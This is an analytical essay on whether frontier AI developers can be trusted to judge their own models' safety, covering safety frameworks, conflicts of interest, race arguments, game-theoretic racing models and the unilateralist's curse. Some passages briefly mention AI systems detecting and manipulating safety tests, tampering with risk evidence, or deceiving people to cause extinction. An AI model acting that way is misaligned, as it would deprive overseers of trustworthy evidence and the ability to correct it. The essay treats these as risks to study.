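# Can the researchers who build advanced AI be trusted to judge its safety?

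## What builders of AI are asked to judge, and what trusting them would mean

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field call them frontier developers. When one of these companies finishes a new model, its own employees usually decide whether the model is safe enough to release. A judgement of a system's safety by the people or company that built it is a self-assessment. How much to trust a self-assessment depends partly on the engineering and partly on the people making it, whose careers, company shares and relationships with colleagues may affect their judgement.

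Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives a fair idea of what a developer does when it wants to sell access to a model it has trained. Staff decide which catastrophes are worth worrying about, such as an attacker using the model to help make a biological weapon. They collect test results on what the model can do, describe the safeguards and how well they work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The chief executive and an employee designated Responsible Scaling Officer make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination", and the board ordinarily hears about it afterwards.

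OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, assesses a model's remaining risk and recommends whether it is safe enough to deploy (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI was rewriting these rules by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards are called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

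### Four judgements inside one decision

"Safe enough to release" bundles together four judgements, and they call for different kinds of knowledge.

Builders must first judge whether the danger exists at all. Anthropic, for example, wants to know whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon, so testers give the model relevant tasks. A good score shows that the model has the ability, but a poor score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have prompted it badly, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests. In a note of 10 February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, which concerns AI that can take over AI research.

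Somebody must then estimate how large the danger is, based on how many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how many would die. A catastrophe that has never happened has no frequency to count, so the answer rests on expert estimates. It is also hard to check the experts' calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster gets feedback every day, but someone who puts the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at one in ten thousand would learn almost nothing about the accuracy of that estimate from even fifty years without one.

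The size of the danger also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic separates the absolute risk of its models from their marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other companies' models already exist. Five companies could each correctly show that their own model adds little to the risk from the other four, while the total risk stays alarming. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own share is small, and it requires the board's explicit approval when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

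Builders are also asked to judge safeguards, the technical measures and processes meant to keep a system from causing harm. These include filters that block questions about pathogens, checks on who gets access, and security to prevent theft of the model's files. Judging whether they suffice means predicting how well they will hold up against people trying to get past them, and a judgment that was right may be wrong within months. Anthropic expects to meet its own standard for protecting against weapon-making by amateurs, but says it cannot give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

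Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, but says the right choices can make them very small. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that even the best practice Anthropic has in mind is "still woefully inadequate". The two may disagree about the facts, and they may also disagree about how much risk is too much, which is the judgement of acceptability.

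Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone in the company agrees the model has a one in ten thousand chance each year of helping to start an epidemic that kills a million people, and a good prospect of speeding up drug discovery. The risk averages 100 deaths a year. The training logs can't show whether the benefit is worth that risk. The answer depends on how much worse a rare disaster is than steady small losses, on whether the people who get the drugs are the people who would face the epidemic, and on whether anybody asked them. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient still decides. In this case more or less everyone is at risk, and most of them aren't the company's customers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that outsiders receive the benefits and bear the risks of outcomes that they have little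 ability to scrutinise or contest.

OpenAI has committed not to deploy a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Engineers can measure how far the risks have fallen, but engineering can't determine how far is sufficient. Builders partly accept this. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which arguments for a system's safety are adequate. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block releases whose risks they find unacceptable.

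These judgements also come up before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, use inside the company and release to the public as separate stages. The earlier stages matter more as the systems get stronger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people; a superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. Developers who misjudge a chatbot usually have time to correct the mistake, but they might have none with a superintelligence they could not control. The judgement that mattered would then be the one made before release, or perhaps before training. By then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so Anthropic recommends that developers with such systems consider the possibility that AI has tampered with the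 key evidence.

### Seeing, disclosing, acting

Anyone who trusts a builder's verdict relies on the builder to notice any danger, disclose it, and act on it. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. People tend to conflate them and end up arguing about the builder's honesty when the problem is that the builder didn't notice the danger.

A team might test its model for skill at designing weapons, find none, and publish every result. It would have cancelled the release at the first bad sign, but its tests were too easy and missed a skill the model had all along. Another team might find the problem, hold the model back for two months and repair it, but leave the episode out of its public report. That model causes no harm, but other developers never learn to look for the same flaw in theirs, and nobody outside can check the repair. A third team might find the danger, describe it fully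 and honestly, and release the model anyway because a rival is about to launch.

Disclosure is harder to judge from outside than it sounds. Developers commonly publish a system card with a new model, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Yet some silence is legitimate. A precise account of how a model could help with a pathogen is itself dangerous, and Anthropic reserves the right to cut passages from its risk reports for public safety, as well as for legal reasons, privacy and the protection of trade secrets. It promises to mark every cut. It also promises an outside review of a nearly uncut version when the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the cuts are so heavy that the public could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.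 Anthropic itself concludes whether the model has crossed that threshold, so this check on self-assessment begins with a self-assessment. (The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can ask for an outside review in other cases.)

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also promises, in a line that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Because the promise takes effect only if Anthropic reaches that belief, its value depends on how well the company judges the danger.

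A company may see a danger clearly and still not act on it. GovAI recounts that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version contains recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone, because if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a version of the race argument, the claim that a careful developer should build dangerous technology because a less careful one otherwise will. The argument may be correct, but an outsider who accepts it can no longer conclude that a company will stop once it has seen and admitted a danger.

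### Why rely on the builders, and why not

The first reason to rely on builders is that they know their model well. They chose the training data, watched the model change and remember the experiments that went wrong. They can also test it with the safeguards switched off. An outside evaluator (a person or body the developer does not employ) often gets little more access than a customer does. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside auditing, but they grant that companies can base their statements on substantial insider access, while outsiders often lack the access they need to assess risk. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it has in mind.

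Builders also live in the world they are changing. If the model helps to start an epidemic, their families catch it too.

Builders would share the consequences of a disaster, but they may still accept risks that the public would not. Let *L* be the loss that a disaster would inflict on each person and *p* its probability. Let *b* be what an ordinary member of the public gains from the release, and *B* what a builder gains, counting salary, shares and reputation. A person who simply weighs expected loss against gain will favour release when *pL* is smaller than the gain. The builder therefore accepts any risk below *B/L*, and the ordinary person only a risk below *b/L*. If *b* is a thousandth of *L* and *B* is a hundredth, the builder will accept a risk of one in two hundred and the ordinary person will not, even though they face the same loss and agree on all the evidence. Some members of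 the public might also reasonably accept more risk than a builder would. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and a patient in that position might accept more risk than a healthy engineer.

The case against builders starts from the same *B*. Builders have a conflict of interest because they gain or lose by their own verdict. A favourable verdict brings in revenue and keeps the company level with its rivals, while an unfavourable one can delay it by months. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that the company can meet a launch date. They also doubt that developers can fully anticipate what their systems will do once in use, a problem that would remain even if builders had no financial stake.

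Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees but uses the point against him, asking whether the industry should police itself when Amodei, who is calling for restraint, runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and the objection doesn't depend on Amodei being dishonest.

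Motivated reasoning alone can bias a safety judgement. It means weighing evidence more leniently when it favours the conclusion one wants. For example, an engineer who hopes to launch on Tuesday might rerun a test after a worrying result but accept a reassuring one the first time. Each rerun is defensible, but together they create a bias that the engineer may never notice. Anyone can check whether a person has a conflict of interest, because it is a fact about that person's position, but finding one does not establish motivated reasoning, which happens in the person's head.

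A company's collective opinion can be biased even if every employee reasons flawlessly. People who consider the work too dangerous mostly don't apply, or they leave, so those who remain to judge the model already thought it worth building. This selection effect doesn't necessarily make the company complacent on every point. Amodei says, again in a passage that thezvi quotes, that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices. But those recruits still chose to join a company that builds advanced AI.

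Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a less informed judge with nothing to gain does better than a well-informed one with a great deal to gain. The answer may well differ between the four judgements. Inside knowledge helps builders judge whether a danger exists, how large it is and whether the safeguards will hold. It gives them no special standing to judge whether everybody else should accept the remaining danger, so even a superb technical record would leave that question open. Anthropic's own rules for choosing outside reviewers exclude people with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. None of its employees could pass that test, including the chief executive, who shares the final say.

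### What evidence could settle

Reasoning alone can't establish how large the bias is, or whether it outweighs the inside knowledge. Experiments in which people judge the same facts with and without a stake can isolate the effect of the stake, but a volunteer with a few dollars riding on the answer is very different from an engineer with a fortune in shares. Scientists and engineers in older fields have also assessed their own hazards, and we can check how those assessments turned out, though historians write books about the disasters and rarely about the all-clears that were correct. The most direct evidence on AI developers comes from comparing their own safety verdicts with what people found later. That record is also lopsided, because a missed danger that has not yet caused trouble looks the same as no danger.

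Anonymous surveys mainly help show whether AI companies disclose what their researchers believe. If researchers are much more pessimistic in these surveys than their employers are in public, the published safety judgments are somewhat less credible, though how much less depends on who responded. Researchers who resign in protest are more believable because they gave up their jobs over their views, but that also makes them less typical.

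An analysis of incentives can show whether someone who sincerely expects a serious chance of catastrophe might still have reasons to keep working on AI. If so, the fact that researchers keep working is weak evidence that they think the work is safe. The histories of individual researchers who changed their minds can show what it took to change them and what they did next, but not how common such changes are, because people who kept their old opinion seldom write about it.

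A bad record among builders would not alone justify giving the decision to someone else. Outside reviewers and regulators also make mistakes, often with less information, and some depend on the developers for access or income. A fair test would compare the builders' judgments with those the available alternatives would have reached on the same systems.

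## Why someone who thinks the work is dangerous may still go on with it

Some of the people who build advanced AI have said it could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a 2023 interview that the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation might be between 10 and 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collect these statements in "Making Sense of the Death Race", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book against building superintelligence.

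All three men went on building. A person can sincerely believe there is a serious chance of catastrophe and still have reasons to continue, some of them respectable. So the fact that they continued doesn't show that they didn't mean what they said, or that they had since decided the work was safe.

### The race argument as the laboratories give it

The most respectable reason is the race argument, and Anthropic was founded partly on it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) concedes that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well, and warns that competition could lead companies or nations to deploy systems they can't trust. The company still trains powerful systems, mainly for research. It expects that many of the worst problems will appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods can't work on small models. It also thinks that if large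 models are very dangerous, only work on them will produce convincing evidence of that.

Anthropic admits that safety research at the frontier might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It says it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research, then began releasing Claude once the gap between it and public systems had narrowed.

So far this is an argument about access to research material, not an argument that a careful company's system will replace a careless one's. A later Anthropic text, which the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes, comes closer to the second argument. It calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

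Other companies started from similar reasoning. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts the sequence, drawing on a history by Leahy and colleagues. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind. Anthropic and then xAI, Elon Musk's company, grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each group may have been right about its predecessor, but none of the newcomers displaced the company it distrusted, so the world ended up with four developers instead of one.

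### The argument in numbers

Researchers can think their work may end in catastrophe and still believe it makes the world safer. Suppose a careful laboratory is deciding whether to build a superintelligence. If it abstains, there is a 90% chance that somebody else will build one, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 15% = 13.5%. The laboratory believes that it could build first, displace the others and run a risk of only 10%, so it builds.

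Now suppose the laboratory is wrong about its own safety, and its true risk is 15%, the same as everyone else's. By going ahead, it has raised the world's risk from 13.5% to 15%, because there was a 10% chance that nobody would have built anything if the laboratory had held back.

Let *q* be the probability that others will build the system if a laboratory doesn't, *r* the risk if they build it, and *s* the risk if the laboratory does. Building first reduces the risk only if *s* is smaller than *qr*. If *q* is 0.9, the laboratory's risk must be more than 10% lower than its rivals', and the only evidence that it is comes from the laboratory's opinion of its own work, formed before the system exists. The race argument therefore can't support the laboratory's assessment of its own safety, because that assessment is one of its premises.

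A laboratory can also go wrong by overestimating its rivals' risk. If their true risk is 11%, abstaining still leaves a 9.9% risk, so a laboratory that correctly puts its own risk at 10% ought to stay out. The safety advantage a laboratory needs also depends on *q*, the probability that rivals will go ahead if it abstains. As *q* approaches 1, that advantage shrinks to nothing, so anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable needs to believe only that they are slightly more careful than their competitors to justify going on.

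The example also assumes that building first displaces the others. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an essay against building AGI, points out that the winner must also stop everyone else from continuing, by military, commercial or persuasive means that nobody has spelled out. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is far more optimistic about the outcome, also doubts that anyone can win this way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he expects capabilities to keep improving on all sides, with no moment when a developer can say it has won.

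If the laboratory fails to displace its rivals, its own risk adds to theirs. Assuming the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.90 × 0.865), or about 22%, compared with 13.5% if the laboratory abstains. Even if the laboratory is right that its own system carries only a 10% risk, building is safer than abstaining only if it is at least about 71% sure of displacing its rivals.

Entering the field can also speed up the race. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's founding statement, complains that the statement leaves out both how Anthropic's actions will affect other laboratories and the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that its founders, funders and employees will face. Suppose one more competitor makes everybody hurry, which adds four percentage points to each developer's risk. The careful laboratory now runs a 14% risk and its rivals 19%. It is still the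 safest developer, but the world would have been better off without it, at 13.5%.

Leaving doesn't undo the added risk from joining if the other laboratories keep hurrying. If the laboratory quit, the risk would then be 0.9 × 19%, or about 17%. It can therefore truthfully claim that quitting would make matters worse, even though joining did too, so a company's good reasons for staying in a race are poor evidence that it was right to enter.

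If everyone could agree to abstain, the risk would fall close to zero for as long as the agreement held. Suppose a company has to stay out of the race to work for an agreement, and the risk is 13.5% if that effort fails. Trying is then safer than building if the chance of success exceeds about 26%, though this comparison leaves out whatever people would lose by waiting for the benefits of AI. A company that can negotiate while it builds can justify trying at lower odds.

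AI researchers often tell Yudkowsky and Soares that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who really thought both outcomes were likely to be horrible would at least bring up an international treaty, and they treat this as a test of sincerity. They also say that nobody gave the China argument when OpenAI began. By their test, Amodei's call in 2026 for the industry to slow down counts in his favour, though it came after years of racing.

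### Reasons that don't require being safer

Someone who appeals to replaceability claims only to make no difference to the outcome, whereas someone who makes the race argument claims to improve it. Musk, who had earlier called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he preferred to be a participant rather than a spectator. Häggström quotes Altman making a similar point in 2019: "technology happens because it is possible."

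This thought comes even more naturally to an employee. An engineer at OpenAI may reason that the company will do the same work without her, and that Google would do it if OpenAI closed. But even a small change in the probability of a huge disaster matters a lot. Suppose a company of 1,000 researchers adds two percentage points to the risk of human extinction, and each resignation removes a thousandth of that. One resignation would then lower everybody's chance of dying by one in 50,000. Many people would accept that much personal risk for a good salary, but across eight billion people, the resignation would save 160,000 lives on average.

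An engineer can argue that resigning would achieve very little because the company would hire somebody equally good next month. That is probably true of many employees, but less true of those the company pays millions, since employers don't usually pay that much for someone they can easily replace.

Hoped-for benefits can justify a risk regardless of what rivals do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose view Häggström discusses, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in order to continue AI development. He puts his own at 2%, arguing that much else threatens humanity and that AI might save us from it. Häggström replies that it is dangerous to apply this limit to each release separately. If every new model from every company carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.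 OpenAI released GPT-5, the model Häggström was worried about, in the month he was writing, and no catastrophe followed. Even with a 2% risk, there would be no catastrophe 98 times in 100, so the good outcome is weak evidence of whether the risk was that high.

Amodei seems to have had the benefits in mind when he said that his own estimate left a 75 to 90 percent chance that "everything goes fine". A few people would find even the end of humanity tolerable. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. A builder with that view might estimate the risk of extinction accurately and still be a very poor judge of whether that risk is acceptable.

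Someone may also go on out of curiosity, without weighing the risks against the benefits. Musk said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has called the prospect of discovery "too sweet". Häggström says Altman's remark echoes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and thought that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them.

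Yudkowsky and Soares think that money and status partly explain why people who consider the work dangerous continue with it, but that cynics overrate these motives. They mention salaries of six or seven figures, expensive equipment, meetings with important people and the prospect of fame on the winning team. They also suspect that in 2015 an executive could attract attention, and tens of millions of dollars, by calling AI a threat to the world, because some funders believed it. If so, builders who say AI is dangerous are not always speaking against their own interests, and their warnings deserve less credit for candour than they may seem to.

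None of this shows whether the danger is real. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another page of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that executives' motives are evidence about how far to trust them, but not about how a superintelligence would behave.

The last reason, which is harder to observe, is that a person may accept an argument that AI could kill everyone, and repeat it in public, without ever feeling it as a fact about their own life. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that what people say, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen can differ. Their example is a founder who said that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there will be great companies". They find no grief or horror in the remark, and doubt that the speaker was picturing the deaths of his friends. Yudkowsky had written in 2006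 that people who would never consider hurting a child can discuss human extinction with perfect calm.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the probability of doom AI builders give may differ from the expectation that guides their actions. This is guesswork about the minds of opponents, and they mostly present it as such. Surgeons and soldiers joke about death while understanding it perfectly well, so builders' jokes about catastrophe don't show that they fail to grasp the danger. But unlike the other hypotheses, this one explains why so few of the people who quote double-digit risks behave as though they faced an emergency. If it is right, asking builders for their probability of doom won't reveal how they will act.

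### A race between teams that know the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what competition alone would do to builders who judge the danger perfectly. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

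In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because either AI would work with probability *s* and the team loses *e* if a rival's AI works. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = μ/(*en*). Teams choose that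 level of safety, or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls when μ is large, because skill then decides the race and cutting safety helps a team little.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, which most people wouldn't expect. When each team knows only its own capability, a team of capability *x* chooses safety *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up. If its lead is Δ, it chooses safety Δ/*e*, again up to 1, so a close race is very dangerous.

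With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can help if each knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because the leading team is then less likely to be weak and reckless. With μ, the importance of skill, at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

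Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that now publish test scores with each release have moved a good way towards full information. The model's measure of enmity, *e*, is also awkward for a company founded on distrust. If its staff think that a rival's AI would serve the wrong people even if it worked, their *e* is high, and the model predicts that they will cut more corners to win.

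The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, that only the winner's precautions matter, that all teams hate each other equally, and that added safety always reduces speed at a fixed rate. If precautions also make a product better, as Anthropic believes some of them do, the pressure to skimp on them weakens. The model also takes the teams straight to equilibrium, with no regulator and no chance to make a deal. Its most important assumption here is that every team knows its own *s* exactly. These builders see the danger as clearly as anyone could, and competition still leads them to run risks that all of them would prefer to avoid.

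### Honest error and the most optimistic team

Even without rivalry or greed, honest mistakes can lead a team to go on with dangerous work. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which each member can carry out a project alone and cares only about the common good. Each member estimates the project's value with some random error. A harmful project still goes ahead if one member overestimates its value badly enough, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate even when the group's average estimate is accurate.

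Suppose ten teams could build a certain system, and its true risk of catastrophe is 10%. Each team makes an unbiased estimate of that risk. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each team goes ahead if its estimate is below 5%.

Suppose the true risk is 10%, and ten teams estimate it independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each team goes ahead only if its estimate is below 5%. A single team gets an estimate that low about 16% of the time, so all ten hold back about 18% of the time (0.841 to the tenth power), and at least one goes ahead about 82% of the time. The teams that go ahead are sincere and competent, but on average they put the risk at about 2.4% (or 2.6% if estimates below zero count as zero), which is about a quarter of the true figure.

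A journalist who interviewed only the teams that were building would find honest people who saw little danger, and might be reassured by their agreement. The journalist would miss the other teams, usually about eight of the ten, which put the risk at 5% or more and aren't building anything. To spot the mistake, the journalist would have to know how many teams had looked at the same project and declined, because nothing about the builders' characters or incentives would reveal it.

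The curse also strengthens the race argument. In this example, a team that declines faces about a 79% chance that at least one of the other nine will go ahead. It may then reasonably decide that, since somebody is going to build the system, a careful team should do it.

In practice, the teams' errors are not independent, because AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, which brings their estimates closer together. If all ten teams made the same error, the chance that anyone went ahead would fall back to 16%, but all ten would then go ahead together. Researchers who agree may also share a bias, and ten companies with the same bias offer no more protection against it than one.

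Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to lift the curse. Members of the group can pool their evidence. They can demand a margin of safety, because their own estimate matters only if it is the most favourable one. They can also leave the decision to the group. In the example of the ten teams, requiring a majority of at least six would cut the chance of going ahead from 82% to about 0.2%. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that the curse afflicts people who ignore their own fallibility, and so is not a flaw in independent action as such. To escape it, a laboratory would have to treat its own optimism as a warning sign when other competent people have declined to build.

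Deciding who gets a vote is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake a project only because they judged it harmful and so never developed the means. A vote limited to those who can proceed would exclude them and favour the enthusiasts. A poll of frontier AI developers would have the same defect.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection from history to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably acted against the judgement of most colleagues with the same access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession and defends unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may simply be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may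 have been too timid for other reasons. They add that the same arithmetic applies to vetoes, so a rule that let any one of ten reviewers block a project would stop too many good ones. The historical record is some reason to tolerate mavericks whose mistakes the rest of us can survive. It is much less reason to tolerate a project whose failure might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record such a failure.

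### "They would die too"

A natural objection is that AI researchers don't want to die, so if the danger were serious, surely the people closest to it would notice and be careful. Shah made the best version of this argument in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that AI systems pursuing goals of their own would not cause human extinction, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future.

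His main reason was that AI would improve gradually. Systems would fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones, and researchers would notice. He didn't think an AI could deceive people well enough to cause extinction without an earlier, clumsier attempt being noticed. He also expected researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. As evidence, he pointed to the large amount of research that followed once somebody noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly. He thought institutions would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anybody else. He contrasted this with nuclear war, in which each side gains something from being able to threaten the other, whereas nobody gains from threatening to build an AI that kills its own makers.

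Shah was already optimistic as a student, so his optimism didn't come from working for an AI company. Six years later he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that he still expected to see problems coming, though he accepted some risk at the point where AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a transcript of a recent interview, he says that his team usually plans three months to five years ahead and doesn't try to foresee every later problem. His views may have made the job acceptable to him, which would be a selection effect.

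His case depends heavily on AI improving gradually. He told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%, in which case researchers' desire to survive would help very little. His fairness example also supports a weaker conclusion than he needs, because it shows an industry fixing systems that are already in use. He acknowledged that companies kept deploying unfair systems while researchers worked on the problem. He thought that was the right decision, and it may well have been for a harm that people can correct afterwards.

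Yudkowsky and Soares reply that inventors have often died of their own inventions. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, was killed in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead that he insisted was safe. Some of their examples are weaker, such as Ronald Fisher, a statistician whose findings helped the case against a link between smoking and lung cancer. He smoked and died of colon cancer, but long-term smokers get that disease only 39% more often than non-smokers, which implies about a 28% chance that his smoking caused it. A handful of famous accidents can't show how often inventors are careless with their lives, but they do show that an expert who wants to live can still fail to see a fatal danger.

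The second part of the reply concerns builders who do see the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they warned Altman and Musk before the founding of OpenAI, and Amodei before he joined it, so these men had heard the arguments. They think the field has since got used to high estimates of the risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range for the chance of a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation is ten thousand times higher. A field can come to treat such a figure as normal even though all its members want to live.

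Wanting to survive doesn't always make people more cautious. In the racing model, a disaster is worth nothing to the team that causes it, yet the teams still take the risk. Shah is right that the fear of dying holds them back, since without it they would have no reason to take precautions, but it doesn't hold them back enough. Someone who accepts the race argument may even build because of that fear. If she believes she has a 13.5% chance of dying if she abstains and a 10% chance if she builds, building gives her the better chance of surviving.

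Even if fear of death made builders scrupulously careful, they would still need the consent of the other people they put at risk, as Häggström's opening example shows. A taxi driver approaches a bridge that is beginning to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver would be risking his own life too, but nobody would think this entitled him to jump without asking. Häggström observes that the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people his company's models might endanger.

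Consent on that scale is hard to define. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth could veto large engineering projects, hardly any would go ahead, and Häggström accepts that this would have prevented much of the progress that made people rich. He asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw neither happening. Voters who understood the question might accept Aaronson's 2% risk, or they might reject even a one-in-a-million risk, which Häggström calculates would still mean 8,000 expected deaths.

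## Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set out to build superintelligence and then changed course

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book against building superintelligence, spent his late teens and early twenties trying to build it. The surviving evidence consists of what he wrote at the time, mostly in messages to mailing lists, and a series of essays from 2008 in which he tries to work out how he could have been so wrong. Where they differ, the older documents are more reliable, and Yudkowsky more or less agrees. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he writes that he can't stand to read his old work, that people who were there have already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure what order the events came in, "let alone what year".

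### Any superintelligence, as soon as possible

In December 1996, when Yudkowsky was seventeen, a correspondent complained that he treated important open questions as settled. Yudkowsky responded in *Re: Singularity-worship* by sending the exchange to the public list, saying that some people apparently still had trouble with his "working definition of the Meaning of Life". By his later account, he wanted any superintelligence, built by whatever method worked, as fast as possible. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors".

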